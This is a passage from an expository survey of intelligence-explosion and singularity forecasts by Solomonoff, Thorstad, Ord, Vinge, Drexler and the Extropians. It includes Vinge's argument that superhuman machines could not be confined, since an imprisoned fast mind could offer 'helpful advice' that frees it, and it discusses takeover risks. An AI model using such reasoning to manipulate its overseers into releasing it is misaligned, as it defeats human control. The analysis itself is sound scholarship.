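A late theory would also shorten the explosion, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. By 2045, at Solomonoff's rate of decline, ten thousand machines would cost about $3 million. The same $10 million a year would then give R = 3.2, and the equations would reach infinity in less than three years.

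In an afterword, Solomonoff corrected two of his estimates. Brain-equivalent hardware might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had said, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least the same factor. He reasoned that human scientists communicate slowly, through speech and text, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other, so two experts' knowledge would be more useful combined in one machine than split between two people.

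Solomonoff's main concern was the volume of new technology, and he worried less than Good about the machines' goals. A scientific community a hundred times as large might make as many advances in a year as a century that produced relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and lasers. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and said that people would be foolish to use technology they could not understand.

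### Would ideas become too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that the growth Good and Solomonoff expected would follow. An intelligence explosion needs very fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. One of his examples is the 1960 population curve, which fitted well for a time and then stopped fitting.

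His main objection is that research has diminishing returns, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry kept adding people and money, while the productivity of its research fell by a factor of eighteen. Machine researchers would face the same difficulty, since the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

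Solomonoff's equations leave this out. In the second one, a given number of researchers halves the cost of computing in the same time however cheap computing has already become. A more realistic version is

d(ln x)/dt = A·c^λ·x^(−β)

where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas become harder to find as technology improves. Ord takes these two exponents from the economist Charles Jones, and shows that machine labour can still produce hyperbolic growth when λ is greater than β. (This is Kremer's condition that ψ + φ be greater than 1, with different letters.) The same condition holds for Solomonoff's model. With constant spending, the growth of c eventually follows c^((1+λ)/(1+β)), and the exponent is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

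Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law give a rough value for β. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If eighteen times the effort was just enough to keep the growth rate constant, then 18^λ equals 3,000,000^β, and β is about 0.19 times λ. Diminishing returns of this size don't prevent the explosion in Solomonoff's equations. With λ = 1 and R = 0.1, they delay the infinity point from 11 years to about 14.5.

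The eighteen-fold fall is therefore much weaker evidence against a takeoff than it seems. Thorstad also uses it against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 model of an intelligence explosion assumed that constant effort had kept Moore's law going. In an earlier draft of his article, Thorstad (2022) concludes that improvement has been getting harder. He is right that effort was not constant and that each doubling takes more of it. But difficulty in Bostrom's model is the effort needed for one more unit of capability, and a doubling in 2014 added millions of times as many transistors as one in 1971. If capability is proportional to the number of transistors, the effort per unit fell enormously, and capability in the corrected model still reaches infinity.

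Thorstad has a better case on that "if". Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. This is partly due to the choice of scale, as in Ord's chess example. But anyone arguing from cheaper computing to more intelligent machines still needs to specify a scale and show that gains on it make machines proportionately better at research. Solomonoff partly avoids the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring their intelligence.

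Chalmers replied to the objection from diminishing returns by arguing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's but led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. The example shows that returns can be high at one point, which nobody disputes, but not that they stay high through many rounds of improvement.

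The historical value of β can't show whether they do, either. It is based on 43 years of one industry, and Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, if it has not ended already. The equations also omit capital. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars each, so researchers alone can't make computing cheaper.

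### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also objects, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If steps that nobody can speed up account for a tenth of the total time, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mining, new factories, equipment and electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

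This removes the infinity from Solomonoff's model. If a tenth of the original four-year halving time is fixed and additional researchers shorten only the rest, the time for costs to halve becomes 0.4 + 3.6/c years, which never falls below about five months. Growth then approaches an exponential.

But the hundredfold growth that Solomonoff called milestone G still arrives, after about 13 years instead of 11. If half of the four years is fixed, it takes about 21 years, and costs never halve faster than every two years, which is no quicker than Moore's law in its best decades. The effect of a bottleneck on a forecast therefore depends on its size and on how sudden the predicted explosion is. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. If progress depended on new chips, a five-month minimum for each generation of hardware would rule out a takeoff that fast, but not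 one lasting a decade.

### Ord's condition for reaching infinity

Ord made the point about delays into a theorem. He treats improvement as a series of rounds, in each of which an AI system helps to produce a better one. Round n takes a time Tₙ, which he calls the generation time, and raises capability by some finite amount. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

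- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to infinity.

Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds of design fit into a finite time. The time per round must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total stays finite. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however much it increases in each round. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite in that time even if it rises by only one unit per round.

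Suppose capability starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, as in Solomonoff's equations, capability becomes infinite after six months. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double exponential, but capability always remains finite.

Growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time had looked like a curiosity, because no value of r produces it in earlier models. Ord shows that if each round takes some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

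Ord credits Solomonoff with a simple model that meets both conditions. In it, computers double in speed in two years. Because the researchers run on computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky emphasized the same series in the 1990s. Solomonoff's 1985 paper doesn't contain this series because its machines multiply instead of speeding up, but the time for costs to halve also shrinks to zero. Ord considers the model instructive but impractical, because sustaining Moore's law has required ever more labour and capital, and new chips take time to make.

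He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can, in seconds, rewrite the software that directs its work, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Designing a better training process for that model takes months, and developing the next method of printing chips can take decades.

Ord finds a different course plausible, in which progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds become shorter and growth is faster than exponential for a while. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at a pace set by machines, and finally levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit could be well below the highest intelligence possible.

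Measurements of AI's progress would not reliably show which course it was on. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, it might look like the start of a hyperbola. But if that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow in proportion to e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times as well as their systems' capabilities. He also thinks AI could be dangerous without following any of these curves. If machines only made research ten times as fast, companies would make a decade of progress every year, and everyone else would have a tenth of the time to respond.

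## Vinge: a singularity defined by superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, who gave the word "singularity" its modern use, thought that any intelligence greater than human would bring about the great change, whether people built it or became it. Good and Solomonoff had expected machines to bring it about. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence researchers have raised to the human level. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that he died in March 2024, six years before the end of the period in which he expected the singularity.

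### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a roughly 900-word column about the idea in the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between, which would hold back progress so that readers could still understand the story's world.

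That passage gives no date beyond "soon" and no method. Vinge supplied both ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity;
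- links between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

The rest of the argument is Good's, except that Vinge did not require the first superhuman intelligence to be a machine, and he expected each new intelligence to arrive sooner than the last. He argued for this speed by analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, because they have to try things out in the world. People can simulate the results in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left animals.

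Vinge called this "an exponential runaway" but wrote no equation. If each step brings the same percentage gain in less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. In 1998 he told a group of commentators that he didn't mean that anything would become infinite.

### Why faster progress was not enough

The 1993 paper quotes Ulam's sentence about the "essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind "normal progress", without any superhuman intellect. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

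Vinge took the idea of a glut from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end to progress. In 1998 he applied it to molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines. He wrote that without superintelligence, even this technology would not lead to a singularity, because tools and design problems would become too complex for people and progress would level off.

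Vinge's definition reflects a prediction that broad acceleration cannot continue for long on human intelligence alone. He offered little evidence for this, though it agrees with the later finding that each further gain in technology takes more research than the last. His forecast requires rapid improvement only in computers, although his paper opens by calling accelerating progress the central feature of the twentieth century. A reader who thought that medicine, transport and energy were stagnating could accept nearly all of the forecast.

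Vinge's forecast was broader than an AI takeoff. The runaway could begin without any AI doing research if people with better brains, or a network of people and computers, created the next, greater intelligence.

### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought it very likely that intelligence amplification was "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Amplification could start from that result, whereas building an AI would require first finding out what people are and then making a machine that reproduced all of it.

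Amplification was also well under way, mostly through engineers who didn't think of their work as amplification. Vinge counted every better way of finding or sharing information as a small increase in intelligence. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The internet was advancing fastest of the projects he listed, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

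He also had more modest projects in mind, such as opening chess tournaments to teams of people and computers to find out what the two could do together. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

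So far AI has advanced faster than intelligence amplification, which Vinge thought would be easier. Brain implants help some paralysed people to type or speak, but none has made a healthy person more intelligent. For some years, teams of people and computers played better chess than computers alone, but then the programs became so strong that a human partner added little. Vinge wrongly assumed that AI builders would have to understand people first. The developers of language models did without that understanding and trained neural networks on huge amounts of human writing. Someone working with such a model is still an example of amplification in Vinge's sense, but the model supplies a growing share of the intelligence.

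### The hardware trend and the window from 2005 to 2030

Three of the four routes depend largely on better computers, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, for which he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

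He kept to those dates. In *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030 unless some catastrophe intervened, and in a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) repeated the whole schedule. He was less strict in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), where he allowed fifty years and added that if he was wrong, that would probably be long enough to show why.

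The hardware trend continued. The fastest computer in the world in mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations per second, and the fastest in 2022 did about 1.1 billion billion. That is 18 million times as fast, or a factor of ten every four years.

But a hardware trend gives a date only if one knows how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power grew tenfold every four years, computers would close the smaller gap in 2004 and the larger in 2032. Vinge didn't explain how he arrived at 2005 and 2030, but disagreement about the brain alone is enough to produce a range that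 wide.

Software adds a further delay of unknown length. Vinge expected its development to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only when hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) later warned programmers against the kind of evidence he had used himself: "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended working out several scenarios and watching for symptoms of each.

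His other argument was that there were several routes to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he called this a further reason for confidence, and by 2010 he considered it one of the strongest. If each of four routes had a 30 percent chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 percent. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would still be 30 percent. Vinge's routes fall between these two cases because three of them need the same improvements in computers.

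As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left. AI systems now surpass nearly everyone at many kinds of intellectual work, but Vinge set a higher standard. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a 2007 talk, defines the singularity by creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" (Vinge, 2007), and no AI system known to the public does that. In the summary of his 1993 paper, Vinge also made a vaguer prediction with an earlier deadline, that within thirty years people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. If today's methods turn out to need only more computing power and refinement to produce such intelligence, that prediction came true on time.

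### The signs he said to watch for

Vinge named several developments that people should see as the singularity approached. Some are in the 1993 paper and others in his 1998 replies.

| Sign | Year | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation replaces higher and higher jobs | 1993 | Well under way; AI systems write a great deal of software and do some research mathematics |
| True technological unemployment, with no new jobs elsewhere | 1993, 1998 | Not yet on a large scale |
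| Creative workers struggle to astonish, because technology makes every effect commonplace | 1993 | Well under way; anyone can generate realistic pictures and video |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Unclear |
| The most powerful software comes from unpredictable, biological methods | 1998 | Yes; developers train large neural networks instead of writing out their rules |
| The best research groups no longer run short of scientists and engineers | 1998 | Not yet, though AI does a growing share of the research |

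The software sign is the most impressive, because Vinge said beforehand what each result would mean. If programmers kept building large systems by predictable engineering, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to methods more like biology, a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the best way to describe the most powerful systems might be in animal terms. Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, fourteen years after his prediction.

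The automation of skilled work is weaker evidence, because it would also happen if AI became very useful but stopped improving somewhat short of the best people. Lasting unemployment would be stronger evidence than automation alone, since it would suggest that machines were taking over new kinds of work as fast as people moved into them.

The spread of ideas is hard to measure. When Vinge began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination with age. His own idea took much longer to spread, and superintelligence became an ordinary subject for politicians and newspapers only about forty years after the *Omni* column.

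### Predicting what nobody can predict

Vinge chose the word "singularity" for a place where a simple model fails, as in mathematics and the physics of black holes. He told Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point", and in 2007 he compared people trying to imagine what lies beyond it to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. He thought this because the creative impetus would no longer come from human beings. A historian or engineer can make reasonable guesses about what other people will invent and want, but has much less basis for guessing what a mind that surpasses people in everything would invent and want.

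He nevertheless made many predictions about the world after the singularity, which there would be no reason to believe if that future were completely unknowable. In the 1993 paper, superhuman minds exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is qualitatively better. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence mistakenly imagined only the fast kind.

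Vinge saw the difficulty. When several commentators disputed the claim in 1998, he separated it into two versions. The mild version, which he considered very credible, is that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to understand. He still felt drawn to the strong version, that people could not understand superhumans at all, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to take seriously the possibility of a superhuman whose conscious self was no deeper than a person's but could draw on extraordinary intuition. People could understand such a creature fairly well.

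Vinge also gave a practical reason for speculating about superhumans, arguing that thinking about them in advance would be a matter of life and death if the transition was gradual. By 2010 he was arguing that the years leading up to the singularity were easier to study than the world after it.

The mild version allows some forecasts. A beginner can predict that a chess master will win without being able to predict any of the master's moves. But the beginner knows that the master is trying to win. Vinge had no theory of what superhuman minds would want, and when he predicted how they would treat people, he relied on analogies, mostly with how people treat animals.

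### How it might fail to happen

Vinge gave more thought than most forecasters to how he might be wrong. In his 1993 paper, he considered two reasons why machine intelligence might be unachievable. Neurons might be far more powerful than people supposed, or the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. In either case, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

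Searle's argument gives little reason to expect this outcome, because it concerns whether a program understands anything, and a program could design chips well without understanding them. In any case, computers kept improving.

By 1998 Vinge thought software the likeliest obstacle. He proposed, half seriously, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

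E = c·log H

where c is a constant. If H doubles every two years, E rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware brings only straight-line progress in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that this was a true law. It does resemble the results Thorstad cites for chess and weather prediction. Yet a straight line still reaches human level eventually, as in Sandberg's model. The law would prevent a singularity only if something also stopped the hardware from improving.

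In his 2007 talk, Vinge described how that could happen. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, and buyers lose interest in faster computers that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends before engineers reach any physical limit. Research on new materials, which depends on better computers, then stagnates. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly computer enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

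Vinge sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. In the first, nuclear powers return to threatening each other with total destruction and eventually carry out the threat. In the second, education and communication bring a peaceful golden age, and the population settles at around three billion, according to *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found the third much more plausible than the second, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best hope of long-term survival.

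The Age of Failed Dreams has not begun. Big software projects still fail, but AI has greatly increased demand for the most advanced chips. Vinge continued to call the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". This ranks it only above other futures in which civilisation survives, and he thought it quite plausible that civilisation would not survive.

### Danger, confinement and competition

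Vinge complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its "most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He thought the world after the singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he thought there might be a more frightening one, in which superhumans keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them so devoted to a single task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital.

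The engineer Eric Drexler, the main proponent of molecular nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results after checking them. Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

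At that ratio the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time. But when the masters take a minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years, and so learns about them slowly. An escape would depend on the masters acting on advice they didn't fully understand. They would be tempted to, because they keep the prisoner for such advice.

The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He gave no evidence about how much less able the machine would be, and if the difference is small, his argument is much weaker.

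Vinge again used competition to explain why nobody could prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, work would continue. Each advance in automation brings such large military, economic and even artistic advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This explains well why each competitor would want to continue, but it doesn't establish that they could never agree to slow down. Rival states have limited weapons that were useful to them, including nuclear missiles, when each could check what the other was doing.

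Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity began, and he cared most about its speed. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from his *IEEE Spectrum* article in which he imagined an experiment that transforms the world in hours. He thought this was possible partly because of the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and partly because of the rise of humans among the animals. The worm is a poor guide to the speed of research, because it only copied itself and didn't have to discover anything.

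In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge called such a transition a "hard takeoff" and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. A "soft takeoff" lasting years would leave time to plan. The worst case he described, in 1998, was a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, took growing risks in the final hours.

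Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route, but he was disappointed. It might let researchers keep up with events, but it could also create "a rather sinister elite". People carry millions of years of evolved aggression, while a machine designed from scratch might be much more benign. In 2005 he therefore recommended open research on amplification that would benefit as many people as possible, since he did not believe anyone could ban secret military work on it.

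By 2007 Vinge doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity. He expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because people can function without a connection to a vast network. When his host asked how long the dangerous period would last, when machines were intelligent enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said "about four hours."

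## Drexler and the Extropians: many technologies advancing at once

Vinge thought that even molecular nanotechnology would stall without superhuman minds to manage it. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology's main proponent, expected it to transform medicine, manufacturing and space travel at about the same time, because all of them depend on how well people can arrange atoms. The Extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California in 1988, took up his forecast and added brain emulation, very long lives and digital money. They made the fullest case for broad acceleration, in which AI was one advance among many.

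### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers, Drexler distinguished two styles of technology. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers. Even a transistor of the time contained trillions of them. Molecular technology would put each atom or molecule where an engineer wanted it. Its central device would be the assembler, a programmable machine smaller than a living cell, which would hold reactive molecules against a workpiece so that they bonded at a chosen spot. Drexler also set limits on assemblers, writing in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

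One assembler working alone could make nothing bigger than a speck, so Drexler wanted assemblers to build more assemblers. He supposed that each could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as some bacteria. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. Their number would grow exponentially, doubling about every 17 minutes, until the raw materials ran out. This calculation covers only the quantity of machinery, not the rate of new inventions.

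Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, explained in the book's foreword why so many fields would change together. Assemblers could make materials stronger and lighter than any in use, which would improve spacecraft. They could also make devices small enough to travel through capillaries and repair cells, which would let doctors heal disease and reverse ageing. For manufacturing, Drexler gave the example of a rocket engine that assemblers would grow in a tank of fluid in less than a day. All these forecasts depend on assemblers, so they are likely to prove right or wrong together.

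Minsky did not think technology had been speeding up. He wrote that television changed the world less than radio had, and radio less than the telephone. Aeroplanes cut journeys from days to hours, but railways and cars had already made a larger change by cutting them from weeks to days. He expected acceleration to start when people learned to stack atoms, after which fifty years could bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times. Evidence for or against such a forecast had to come from physics and chemistry rather than past trends.

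### The route through proteins

Drexler's best evidence was the living cell. Its ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, so programmable molecular machines are clearly possible. Biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty pieces and watched the pieces reassemble themselves in a test tube. Drexler proposed that engineers design new proteins, have bacteria make them, and use them as the motors and bearings of tiny robot arms, which could then build tougher machines.

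The obstacle was that nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers could choose proteins that folded predictably, which is easier than explaining how natural ones fold. By 1986, engineers had managed this only with chains of a few dozen amino acids.

Drexler was right about protein design. Researchers now design new proteins routinely, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts how natural proteins fold. But forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

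Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he described its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out that rockets could leave the Earth decades before anyone launched one that did. This method can show that a machine is possible, but not when it will be built or whether anyone will pay for the development it requires.

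The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, denied that assemblers were possible. He argued that an arm placing one atom would need more "fingers" to control the neighbouring atoms, that there would be no room for them, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had proposed guiding reactive molecules, and that enzymes and ribosomes do this without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon. Ribosomes prove that programmable machines can build proteins, but not that such machines could build nearly everything else, as Drexler's proposal required.

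### Automated engineering as an accelerator

Drexler gave AI its own chapter, in which he separated technical AI, which designs and tests physical things, from social AI, which deals with people. Automated engineering needed only technical AI, which he thought could grow out of the computer-aided design engineers already used. Assemblers would make computers far faster, and design programs running on those computers would produce better assemblers and much else. A system a million times as fast as a human engineer would do more than a century of design work in an hour.

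This comes close to the feedback in Good's argument, but Drexler did not expect AI to be the only cause of change. He thought engineers could design many products before the first assembler existed, so its arrival would bring a flood of new technology even if all the designers were human. AI would enlarge the flood and bring technology to the limits of natural law much sooner. In Minsky's foreword, intelligent machines come last, as one more thing people could choose to build from tiny parts. A reader could accept the case for assemblers without expecting an AI takeoff.

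AI has in fact come first. The leading systems run on chips still made by bulk technology, and they learned to handle language before they became useful engineers.

### What Drexler feared

Drexler warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines both threatened human life. The best-known danger is "grey goo", in which replicators escape and consume living things as raw material. He also worried that a government with replicators and AI could multiply its weapons very quickly, and that it would have less reason to keep its people alive if it no longer needed their labour.

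He didn't think anyone could stop the research. According to a review, Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, he argued that competition drives technology forward, that the risk of a fatal error grows as the pace quickens, and that people must therefore get better at foresight. His proposals included sealed laboratories for the first assemblers and defences built in advance. (Vinge's objection to confinement was a reply to his similar plan for superhuman machines.)

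Drexler later thought the fear of grey goo was exaggerated. In a paper announced in Foresight Institute's *Institute of Physics Publishes Article on Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories could produce goods in bulk without any self-replicating machine that might escape control. This argument answers the fear of an accident well but the fear of a weapon less well, since someone could still build a replicator on purpose.

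### FM-2030 and his hundredth birthday

Some transhumanists had put dates on their forecasts before Drexler's book. In a 1981 article excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, the Iranian-American writer F. M. Esfandiary predicted that the world would be in "a new orbit in history" around 2010. He expected that disease would no longer exist, life expectancy would be indefinite, and people would live all over the solar system. He later changed his name to FM-2030 because he was convinced he would live to see 2030, the year he would turn 100.

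By 1989 he was more cautious. In an interview that Danaylov (2012) posted in *Are You A Transhuman*, he said that anyone alive around 2010 had a very good chance of being alive in 2030, and that anyone alive in 2030 had an excellent chance to "coast to immortality". The first prediction was modest, since most people under sixty could already expect to live another twenty years, but the second requires medicine to improve faster than people age.

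FM-2030 died in July 2000, aged 69. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, stores his body in liquid nitrogen. SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020) gives 2030 as the year planned for his revival, but nobody knows how to revive a frozen human brain.

Forecasters seem prone to choosing dates early enough to save their own lives. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the roboticist Rodney Brooks's memory of a 1993 talk by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and found that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. This is an anecdote about a sample of unknown size, and a forecaster with a motive may still be right. But it is a good reason to give little weight to such dates when they come without a calculation.

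### The Extropian movement

Max More, a British philosophy student who had changed his name from O'Connor, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies of the first issue. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000). A year later the website absorbed the magazine, which by then had several thousand subscribers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote the essay, had taken part in the email list, whose archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people.

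"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and More used it for intelligence, vitality and the capacity to improve. The Observer (1995) reported that members had their own handshake and greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" Goertzel counted the scientists Minsky, Drexler and Moravec among the well-known names behind the movement, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote to the list. One issue of the magazine, Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), had articles by Moravec, by the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash and by J. Storrs Hall on computers built with nanotechnology.

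In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) set out seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. He then gave an unranked list of fifteen developments that would speed up the transformation of human life, and didn't suggest that any one would drive the rest. AI is tenth on the list, after developments such as genetic engineering, virtual reality and worldwide data networks, and molecular nanotechnology is last.

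Part of More's evidence for acceleration was that more researchers were studying ageing, computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology than in all of history. This measures effort, which can rise steeply while results per researcher fall, as Thorstad's figures on drug research and Moore's law show.

### How the hopes depended on each other

Several of the movement's greatest hopes needed nanotechnology, so the fifteen items on More's list were not fifteen separate chances of success. The group's list of frequently asked questions, which Hibbert, Eder and colleagues partly reprinted in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, makes this dependence clear. Dave Krieger wrote the answers on cryonics and on uploading, the movement's word for brain emulation.

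Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Krieger wrote that freezing left cracks in the tissue whose sides still fitted together, so molecular machines might one day repair them, along with whatever had killed the patient. He thought the chance of revival was small but better than the zero chance after burial. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle put the argument as a table with four outcomes. A person who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it doesn't, and a person who doesn't sign up is dead either way. Robert Munafo, who maintains the reprint, compares this to Pascal's wager. The table leaves out the price and the probability that cryonics works, which someone deciding whether to pay needs to know.

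Nanotechnology would provide the tools to map a brain without destroying it and the computers to run the uploaded copy. Tiny computers might replace a person's neurons one at a time, without interrupting consciousness. Krieger expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times as fast as a brain.

Hanson thought the effects of uploading would be easier to foresee than those of the other technologies. In Extropy (1994) he wrote that people would probably colonise space and build things atom by atom eventually, but that so much else might change first that nobody could predict with much confidence how either would affect ordinary life.

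### A singularity at the moment of fastest progress

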